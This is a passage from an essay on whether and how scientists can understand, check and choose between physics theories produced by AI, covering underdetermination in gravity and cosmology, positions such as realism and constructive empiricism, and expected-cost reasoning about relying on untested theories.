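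The baseline system's curves consist of a finite number of straight pieces, so after its last bend the longitude curve continues in a straight line forever. The system would therefore predict that, in the distant future, Mars drifts steadily across the sky and never turns back at opposition. Anyone who knows how the system works can see this without running it, which is de Regt's test applied to a network. Understanding a model helps people check it because they can anticipate where it will fail instead of waiting for a failure.

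But good tests can sometimes replace understanding. Freeborn also trained a network to add two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 110 and 5 give 2. The training data contained 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got nearly all of those right but did badly on the others, as one would expect if it had mostly memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs suddenly rose to almost 100%. The researcher could detect this change from the test scores without looking inside the network. This worked so well partly because the researcher could list every possible question, which nobody can do for a theory of physics.

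Freeborn suspects that most deep learning systems have what he calls fractured understanding. Such a system learns real regularities, but as a patchwork of rules that each work for only one region of inputs. A small change in the input can cross into another region and make the system behave differently. If an AI's theory exists only in a network of this kind, its past predictive success is a poor guide to how well it will predict in new situations.

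A theory written in equations is much easier to check, even if it fails de Regt's test. Any competent physicist or independent program can calculate what it predicts under new conditions. Without an intuitive grasp of the theory, physicists may have to calculate thousands of cases to find the interesting ones, but that takes little computing time.

### Which theory suggests the next one?

Two theories with identical predictions can still lead people to try different new theories. In his 1964 lecture *Seeking New Laws*, Feynman imagined two theories with different ideas behind them and exactly the same consequences. No experiment could show which was right, but he thought physicists should keep both in mind, because a small, natural change to one may correspond to a large, complicated change to the other.

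The Newtonian, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian forms of mechanics all predict the same motion for a mass on a spring, but some lead more easily to quantum mechanics. Physicists can get from the Hamiltonian form to Schrödinger's equation by replacing the momentum with an operation on a wave. The Lagrangian form led Feynman to another version of quantum mechanics, in which every possible path between two points contributes to the result. Both steps are harder to see from Newton's form, which uses forces.

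A new formulation can also speed up work within a theory. The physicist Slotnick once told Feynman that he had spent six months calculating how electrons scatter off neutrons in the case where the electron transfers no momentum. Feynman had done the calculation for any amount of transferred momentum the previous evening, using methods he had developed for his own formulation of the physics.

TeachThought's *Richard Feynman On Knowing Versus Understanding* quotes another of Feynman's stories, about astronomers who predict eclipses by arithmetic without knowing that the moon orbits anything. A young man suggests that the moon might be a ball of rock moving through space. In Feynman's lecture, the astronomer dismisses him because the arithmetic gives better forecasts. The astronomer was right about the forecasts, but the young man's idea was the one that could lead to a theory of gravity. But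 Feynman did not think that ideas always help. He said that someone who guesses only equations has fewer prejudices, and that it is "very hard to say" which approach works better.

Feynman described the difference between his two theories as psychological, but if machines develop the next theory, it is unclear whose psychology matters. *The Legibility Problem* (Carter, 2026) describes how quickly people became unnecessary in chess. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament against grandmasters and supercomputers. After DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game in 2017, a human partner added nothing to the computer's play. If the same happens in theoretical physics, progress will no longer depend on whether a theory gives people ideas.

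Part of what makes a theory fruitful doesn't depend on who uses it. To include a second planet in Newton's theory, one adds another force to the sum. A theory that describes each orbit as a perfect ellipse has nowhere to add that force, which is as inconvenient for a machine as for a person. Freeborn also cites the hypothesis that neural networks often split an ability into fragments and tangle them with other abilities, which makes it hard to change one thing without disturbing the rest. A theory structured this way would probably be hard for a machine to extend too.

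Machines should therefore also benefit from theories with a few separable parts, which people tend to find readable. Familiar concepts and pictures are less useful to machines. Feynman's remark remains a good reason to prefer a well-organised theory to a tangled one, but as machines take over more of the work, it will be a weaker reason to prefer a human-readable theory.

### How long understanding takes

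Krenn's research group has often obtained AI results that worked before anyone understood them. In 2017, the group used a program to discover a new way to entangle photons (give particles of light a shared quantum state). The group usually needs weeks to understand the physics behind such a solution.

The group then built a program called Theseus, based on de Regt's idea that people who understand a solution can apply it elsewhere. Theseus represents an experiment as a graph (points joined by lines) and removes as much of the graph as it can. Physicists can usually understand the result immediately. In one case, Theseus found a way to entangle particles that each have two states and to signal when this had succeeded. The researchers saw at once why it worked and extended it to particles with more states.

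AI-generated designs for gravitational-wave detectors have been harder to understand. These instruments measure tiny ripples in spacetime, and hundreds of researchers have spent decades designing them. Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari used AI to find more than a dozen designs that should be more sensitive. After half a year of analysis, the team could calculate that the designs worked but still could not explain the general idea behind them.

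People have made some progress with individual designs. Quanta Magazine reported in 2025 that physicists needed months to understand one layout, which sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring. The design would have made the American LIGO detectors 10 to 15% more sensitive. Understanding how one layout works is easier than finding a principle that covers all of them, which may be why the two accounts sound so different.

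All of these cases are designs for experiments that obey accepted physics, so the researchers could confirm with standard software that each design worked before they understood it. An AI's theory with new laws could not be checked this way, and it might take longer to understand.

### Making AI theories readable

Kaiser and colleagues distinguish three responses to an AI that makes accurate but unexplained predictions. Scientists can simply accept the predictions, try to understand the model's internal workings, or ask the AI for a theory in equations. Kaiser and colleagues want AI systems that can produce such a theory. They see no need to inspect an AI's internal workings if its theory is clear, since human theorists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity with their papers. But the equations must be connected to concepts that people share, because an equation like "x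 = y × z" is not a scientific theory until someone specifies what the letters stand for.

Physicists can also build a network around a known theory. Perimeter Institute's *Solving AI's black box* describes a proposal to make a network's outputs follow the statistics of a quantum field theory, so that researchers can work back from the outputs to the physics. This should make the network easier to interpret, but it is unlikely to reveal a rival theory outside the chosen framework.

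Krenn and Champion propose a "Teacher AI" that explains the results of other AI systems. It would answer questions, draw diagrams, run simulations and set exercises to test what its students had learned. When they wrote, they had seen no practical work on such a system. Carter wants something similar, which he calls a translation layer between human and AI science, and archives that make AI findings easier to examine. He worries that useful discoveries will otherwise get lost among huge numbers of results that nobody can interpret.

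An AI teacher might give a clear explanation that doesn't match the theory. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that people could come to depend on AI to explain theories as well as to produce them, with no obvious way to end that dependence. De Regt's test offers a partial check. After the lessons, physicists could predict roughly what the theory implies in some new cases, and an independent program could calculate the exact results for comparison. If the physicists were often wrong, they would not have understood the theory, even if the lessons seemed clear.

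### Should scientists insist on a readable version?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) assume that AI is more accurate than people at every core task of science, and still argue for human understanding. They want the scientific community to be able to explain and challenge its claims, and to keep the skills it would need without a particular AI system. An accurate system may become inaccurate in a new field, and someone has to be able to notice. They also value understanding for its own sake and think a society can't really govern itself if it can't question the knowledge it acts on.

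One objection is that scientists have always relied on things they don't personally understand. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on. Heidari and Mohseni reply that somebody in the community does understand those results, and colleagues can question that person and hold them responsible. If no person understood the AI's theory, scientists would have nobody to question about it.

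The argument against strictly requiring understanding is that it would rule out true theories. Physicists who applied Huygens's standard of intelligibility would have rejected Newton's law of gravity, which was at least very nearly right. Some subjects may also have no true theory that a person could understand. A living cell's behaviour, for instance, depends on thousands of kinds of interacting molecules, and perhaps no short summary captures it.

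Waiting for understanding can also do harm. Carter notes that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. Doctors also used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked. Carter argues that people can't put a discovery to use if they can't interpret it, but metformin suggests that they need to understand a drug only well enough to make, test and give it safely.

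Heidari and Mohseni would let people use an AI's result once it had passed its tests, with the label "verified but not yet understood", and give priority to research that might explain it. They accept that explaining results that already work would take time away from finding new ones. The label would suit an AI's theory that matched the accepted one on every test but that nobody could yet follow. Physicists would know from the label how far they could examine the theory for themselves, and it would not imply that the theory was less likely to be true.

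A readable version of a theory can be an approximation. The simpler pendulum law, for example, only approximates the sine law, but it works well for small swings and is easier to use. If an AI's theory were too complicated for people, they might learn an approximation and its limits, and leave the full equations to computers. Requiring people to understand only an approximation would exclude fewer true theories, but it would still exclude any that have no simple approximation.

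## What should one believe when nothing decides between the theories?

Scientists may fully understand two theories and still have no way to choose between them. Perhaps nobody can translate one into the other, no available test can distinguish them, and each is simpler in a different respect. Physics already has examples in gravitational theory and cosmology, and philosophers disagree about what a reasonable person should believe in such cases.

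### Curvature, torsion and non-metricity

General relativity attributes gravity to the curvature of spacetime. Two other theories have the same field equations, which relate spacetime to the matter in it, but one attributes gravity to torsion and the other to non-metricity. *The Geometrical Trinity of Gravity* (2019) describes all three.

Each of these properties depends on a rule for carrying an arrow from place to place while keeping it "parallel" to itself. The surface of the earth allows at least three such rules:

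- **Curvature.** Someone walks straight ahead and keeps the arrow at a fixed angle to the path. She goes from the equator to the north pole, down to the equator a quarter of the way round the globe, and back along the equator to the start. The arrow has turned by 90 degrees, and curvature measures this turning.
- **Torsion.** She keeps the arrow's length and compass bearing the same. After a round trip it always points the way it did at first, so there is no curvature (the rule fails at the poles, where compass bearings make no sense). But from latitude 45 degrees, going 100 km north and then 100 km east takes her to a point about 1.6 km from where she would arrive by going east first. Torsion measures this gap.
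- **Non-metricity.** She keeps the number of degrees of latitude and longitude that the arrow spans. There is now no turning and no gap, but an arrow that spans one degree of longitude shrinks from 111 km at the equator to 56 km at latitude 60. Non-metricity measures the change in length.

Distances on the globe are the same under every rule for carrying arrows. Likewise, the three theories of gravity give the same distances and times, but they differ on which rule describes the physical world. In general relativity, a falling apple follows the straightest path through curved spacetime, whereas in the torsion theory spacetime has no curvature and gravity acts on the apple much as a force would.

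Physicists derive the field equations from an action, which is a Lagrangian added up over all of space and time. The three theories have different Lagrangians, but their actions differ only by a boundary term, which depends only on what happens at the edges of the region. The mass on a spring shows why such a term doesn't change the equations. Its Lagrangian is ½v² − ½x². Adding xv changes the total for any path by half the square of the final position minus half the square of the starting position. If the mass goes from x = 1 to x = 0, every path's total falls by ½, so the same path still satisfies the condition.

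In *Underdetermination in Classic and Modern Tests of General Relativity*, Wolf, Sanchioni and Read (2023) conclude that all three theories pass every test that physicists usually count in favour of general relativity, from Mercury's orbit to gravitational waves. They also discuss a fourth theory, a descendant of Newton–Cartan gravity developed in the 2010s. It is not relativistic, yet it gives exactly Einstein's predictions for Mercury, the bending of light and the effect of gravity on clocks. It has no gravitational waves, so the direct detection of those waves, announced in 2016, counts against it.

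### Are the three theories really equivalent?

*Equivalent Gravities and Equivalence Principle* (Mancini, Tino and Capozziello, 2025) argues that the three theories may still differ in what they imply we would observe. General relativity assumes the equivalence principle. One version of the principle requires that at every point some freely falling observer finds no effects of gravity. Physicists can recover the principle from the other two theories without assuming it. Mancini and colleagues infer that it may not be fundamental and might fail somewhere, perhaps for quantum particles. The MICROSCOPE satellite has shown that different materials fall at the same rate to about one part in 10¹⁵, while tests with atoms have reached about one part in 10¹².

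Critics reply that theories with the same dynamics must fail together, so a violation would count against all three. That seems right for the theories in their present form. Mancini and colleagues say that their argument encourages the search for a violation but does not predict one. They also treat the two theories that do not rely on the principle as a reason to doubt that it is fundamental. This is weak evidence, because physicists chose the details of both theories to match general relativity.

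A stronger challenge is that the three theories match only if matter does not respond separately to the rule for carrying arrows, as Tiwari (2026) points out in *On Gauge Gravity's 'Hypermomentum Challenge' to the Geometric Trinity*. In the related Einstein-Cartan theory, energy produces curvature and the spin of particles such as electrons produces torsion, so spinning particles should follow slightly different paths. *Motion of Test Particles in Spacetimes with Torsion and Nonmetricity* (2023) makes a similar case against the equivalence. Nobody has detected the effect, which is hard to find because the spins in a large object mostly cancel out. The equivalence thus rests on an auxiliary assumption about matter that a future experiment could overturn, as Laudan and Leplin would expect.

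### Rivals as close as one likes

*Permanent Underdetermination from Approximate Empirical Equivalence in Field Theory* (Pitts, 2011) describes a case in which experiments may never decide between theories even though their predictions differ. Photons have no mass in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism but some mass in Alexandru Proca's version, where each possible mass gives a different theory with slightly different predictions. If photons really have no mass, better experiments will rule out ever smaller masses, but no experiment with finite precision can rule out all of them. Pitts calls this permanent underdetermination. Nobody can dismiss it by saying the rivals are one theory in two notations, because their predictions differ.

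A photon mass too small to detect would still change the theory's structure. In Maxwell's theory many potentials correspond to the same field, whereas in Proca's only one does. Physicists also have a precedent for taking tiny masses seriously, since they assumed for decades that neutrinos were massless and then found that they have mass.

Wolf and Read (2025), in *Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology*, find the same problem in cosmology. Dark energy, which is speeding up the universe's expansion, may come from a field that fills all of space and rolls slowly towards lower energy, like a ball on a hill. In suitable units, the field's energy might be 1 − ½φ² in one model and ½(1 + cos(√2φ)) in another, where φ is how far the field has rolled from the top. At φ = 0.1 both energies are about 0.995 and differ by less than one part in 100,000. At φ =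 2 the energy is −1 in the first model but about 0.02 in the second. Observations suggest that the field, if it exists, has not rolled far. Yet the universe eventually collapses in models of the first kind, while only the acceleration ends in models of the second kind.

Inflation, a proposed burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe, presents a similar difficulty. Cosmologists compare models of it mainly by two numbers, the strength of the gravitational waves it produced and how the strength of its density ripples varies with their size. Several families of models can now produce almost any pair of values that observations allow, including waves far too weak for the next generation of instruments to detect. This undermines cosmologists' earlier hope that measuring the two numbers would identify the right model. Wolf and Read think other kinds of evidence are very unlikely to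 help, barring a revolution in what cosmologists can observe.

### Letting explanation decide

Scientific realists hold that people should believe in the unobservable things that the most successful theories posit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, many consider the no-miracles argument the best case for this view. The argument is that the success of science would be miraculous if its theories were not at least roughly true. When two theories are equally successful, a realist can believe the one that explains the evidence better.

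Wolf and Read give an example of how this might work for inflation. The Higgs field is the only field of the required type that experiments have confirmed. In its simplest form it would have produced ripples far larger than those observed, but a version with an extra link to gravity fits the data. If future measurements matched this version's predictions closely, cosmologists would have a good reason to prefer it to hundreds of models that each require a new field.

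The no-miracles argument by itself gives no reason to prefer one of two tied theories, because both have the same successes. Van Fraassen also objected that the best explanation anyone has thought of may be the best of a bad lot. Explanatory virtues can also conflict. Tiwari notes that the three matched theories of gravity posit less than the theory with spin and torsion, but that theory makes fewer unsupported assumptions about matter and treats gravity more like the other forces. A realist who prefers an AI's theory for its virtues therefore has to say which virtue she means and why it is a sign of truth. Unlike a preference for familiar geometry, Copernicus's advantage over Ptolemy meets this standard, because it raised the probability of the evidence.

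### Believing only the observable part

Van Fraassen's own view, constructive empiricism, requires less belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008) quotes his definition: "acceptance of a theory involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including those that nobody ever observes. A constructive empiricist takes a theory's claims about electrons literally but need not believe them.

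This view is attractive because it carries less risk of error. A true theory is always empirically adequate, but an adequate theory may be false, so a theory is at least as likely to be adequate as to be true. If an AI's theory is empirically equivalent to the accepted one, a constructive empiricist can consider both adequate and use whichever is more convenient. She can do the same with Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics.

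Critics usually object to the line van Fraassen draws between observable and unobservable. He counts Jupiter's moons as observable because an astronaut could go and look at them, but he doesn't count things that people can detect only with instruments. Critics ask why the limits of human eyesight should determine what it is reasonable to believe.

Constructive empiricism is also little help when two theories agree only on the available tests. The universe will either collapse or not, so at most one of the two dark energy models is empirically adequate. A constructive empiricist would have to go just as far beyond the data as a realist does to call either one adequate. Wolf and Read conclude that permanent underdetermination should worry anti-realists too.

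### Believing what the rivals share

Structural realists believe the relations that a theory describes but are more cautious about the things it relates. In 1989 John Worrall supported this view with an example from the history of optics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel calculated the share of light that glass reflects, thinking of light as vibrations in an elastic ether. For light that hits the glass head-on, the share is ((n − 1) ÷ (n + 1))², where n measures how much the glass slows the light. This gives 4% when n = 1.5. Maxwell's theory gives the same formula without an elastic ether, so someone who had believed only Fresnel's equations would not have had to give up that belief.

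The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Worrall's view as purely about what people can know. In 1998, James Ladyman went further and argued that structure is what fundamentally exists. *How not to be a Realist* (Votsis 2012) calls the original version of Ladyman's view the "no objects view".

This approach works fairly well for dark energy. Near the top of the hill, the models have almost the same energy curve, a constant minus a multiple of φ². Wolf and Read recommend believing in this common core. Cosmologists can then test a whole family of models at once, and the core would survive if one of the models turned out to be faulty. But the core leaves open whether the universe will collapse. The approach fails for inflation, because inflation has already ended, and how it ended depends on parts of the curve that the models don't share.

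For gravity, the common core is itself one of the rivals, general relativity. Any set of distances and times determines exactly one rule for carrying arrows that has no torsion and never changes their length, and general relativity uses that rule. *Is there any Trinity of Gravity, to start with?* (2024) argues on similar grounds that the choice of curvature was never arbitrary. Wolf and colleagues are more hesitant, because the extra structure in the other two theories might help physicists connect gravity with particle physics. In 2023 they knew of no deeper theory that included all three, but *The Pre-geometric Origin of Geometric Trinity of Gravity* (2026) has since proposed a single physical source for curvature, torsion and non-metricity.

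The main objection to structural realism is that the evidence may not settle which structure is right any more than it settles the rest of a theory, as *On Structuralism's Multiple Paths through Spacetime Theories* argues. Curvature and torsion are both structures, so a physicist who decides to believe in structure still doesn't know which of them to believe in. To apply structural realism to an AI's theory, physicists would list the equations that follow from both that theory and the accepted one, and believe those. If the two theories shared only their observable predictions, a structural realist would believe no more than a constructive empiricist.

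### Calling both true, or keeping one's own

Quine was drawn to two other answers at different times. One is to call both theories true. The apple's path is straight in general relativity and not in the torsion theory, but a physicist could remove this apparent contradiction by treating "straight" as a different word in each theory. The other answer is to keep one's own theory and call the rival false or meaningless, while still using the rival when it is helpful.

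Calling both theories true is tolerant, but it may hide a real disagreement. If there is a fact about whether spacetime is curved, giving a word a different meaning in each theory does not change that fact. Nor can this approach reconcile theories that make different predictions. If one theory predicts that a universe will collapse and the other predicts that it won't, redefining words can't make both predictions true.

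The effort of changing every textbook for no gain in accuracy is a good reason to go on using the accepted theory, but it is not evidence that the theory is true. People also have to judge from some starting point, which favors the theory they already hold. But a community brought up on the AI's theory could reject the accepted theory on the same grounds.

### Spreading probability over the rivals

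Someone who doesn't want to choose can give each theory a probability. Pitts considers how this would work for the mass of the photon. Suppose a physicist gives 50% to a mass of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over masses from 0 to 100 units. If experiments then rule out everything above 1 unit, the probability of zero mass rises to 99%. A colleague might instead spread the other 50% evenly over the 20 powers of ten below 100 units. The same experiments rule out only two of these, so her probability of zero mass rises only to 53%.

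Better experiments would eventually bring the two physicists closer to agreement, but there may be a limit to how precise experiments can get. Pitts cites an estimate that the age of the universe makes it impossible to measure masses below about 10⁻⁶⁶ grams, so the physicists might never fully agree. He admits that it isn't clear whether the probability that photons have mass should be 55% or one in 100,000, though few physicists would now choose 55%.

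The probabilities would be at least as hard to justify for an AI's theory. But a physicist can give a range, such as 5% to 40%, and check whether any of her decisions depend on where in that range the probability lies.

### Relying on a theory where nobody has tested it

Believing a theory means thinking it is true. Working with it means calculating with it, teaching it or looking for new ideas in it, which people can do without believing it. Engineers work with Newton's laws although they know that relativity is more accurate. Relying on a theory in untested conditions means letting something valuable depend on what it predicts there. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how probable the theory is.

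Suppose an AI's theory and the accepted one make the same predictions about how a new alloy weakens with heat up to 400°C, the highest temperature anyone has tested. A power company needs a pipe that works at 600°C. The accepted theory predicts that an ordinary pipe will hold, and the AI's theory predicts that it will burst. Both predict that a reinforced pipe, which costs $2 million more, will hold. The table shows the extra costs in millions of dollars if a burst would cost $100 million.

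| | If the accepted theory is right | If the AI's theory is right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pipe | 0 | 100 |
| Reinforced pipe | 2 | 2 |

If the AI's theory has a 10% chance of being right and the accepted theory 90%, the ordinary pipe has an expected cost of $10 million. The company should buy the reinforced pipe, even though it is probably unnecessary. If the pipe ran through an empty building, the evidence and probabilities would be the same, but a burst would cost only $5 million. The expected cost would then fall to $0.5 million, and the ordinary pipe would be the better choice.

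When a burst costs $100 million, the reinforced pipe is the better choice if the AI's theory has more than a 2% chance of being right. An engineer who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 40% can therefore agree on the pipe without settling which theory to believe. They could also test the alloy at 600°C first. If the AI's theory has a 10% chance of being right, a conclusive test would be worth up to $1.8 million, because the company would then have only a 10% chance of needing to spend $2 million on the reinforced pipe. The choice between the theories doesn't affect the decision below 400°C, and it wouldn't at any temperature if the theories were empirically equivalent.

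Someone who distrusts all such probabilities might choose to avoid the worst outcome, which also means choosing the reinforced pipe. But an AI could produce a theory that predicts disaster for any pipe by adding a term that vanishes at every tested temperature. The company has to be able to dismiss theories like that, and it can do so by assigning them low probabilities. At a probability of one in 100,000, the threat of a $100 million burst justifies spending only $1,000.

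If instead the accepted theory predicts a burst and the AI's theory predicts that the ordinary pipe will hold, the company should buy the ordinary pipe only when the AI's theory has more than a 98% chance of being right. When failure is this expensive, an untested theory can justify adding a precaution at a much lower probability of being right than it needs to justify leaving one out.
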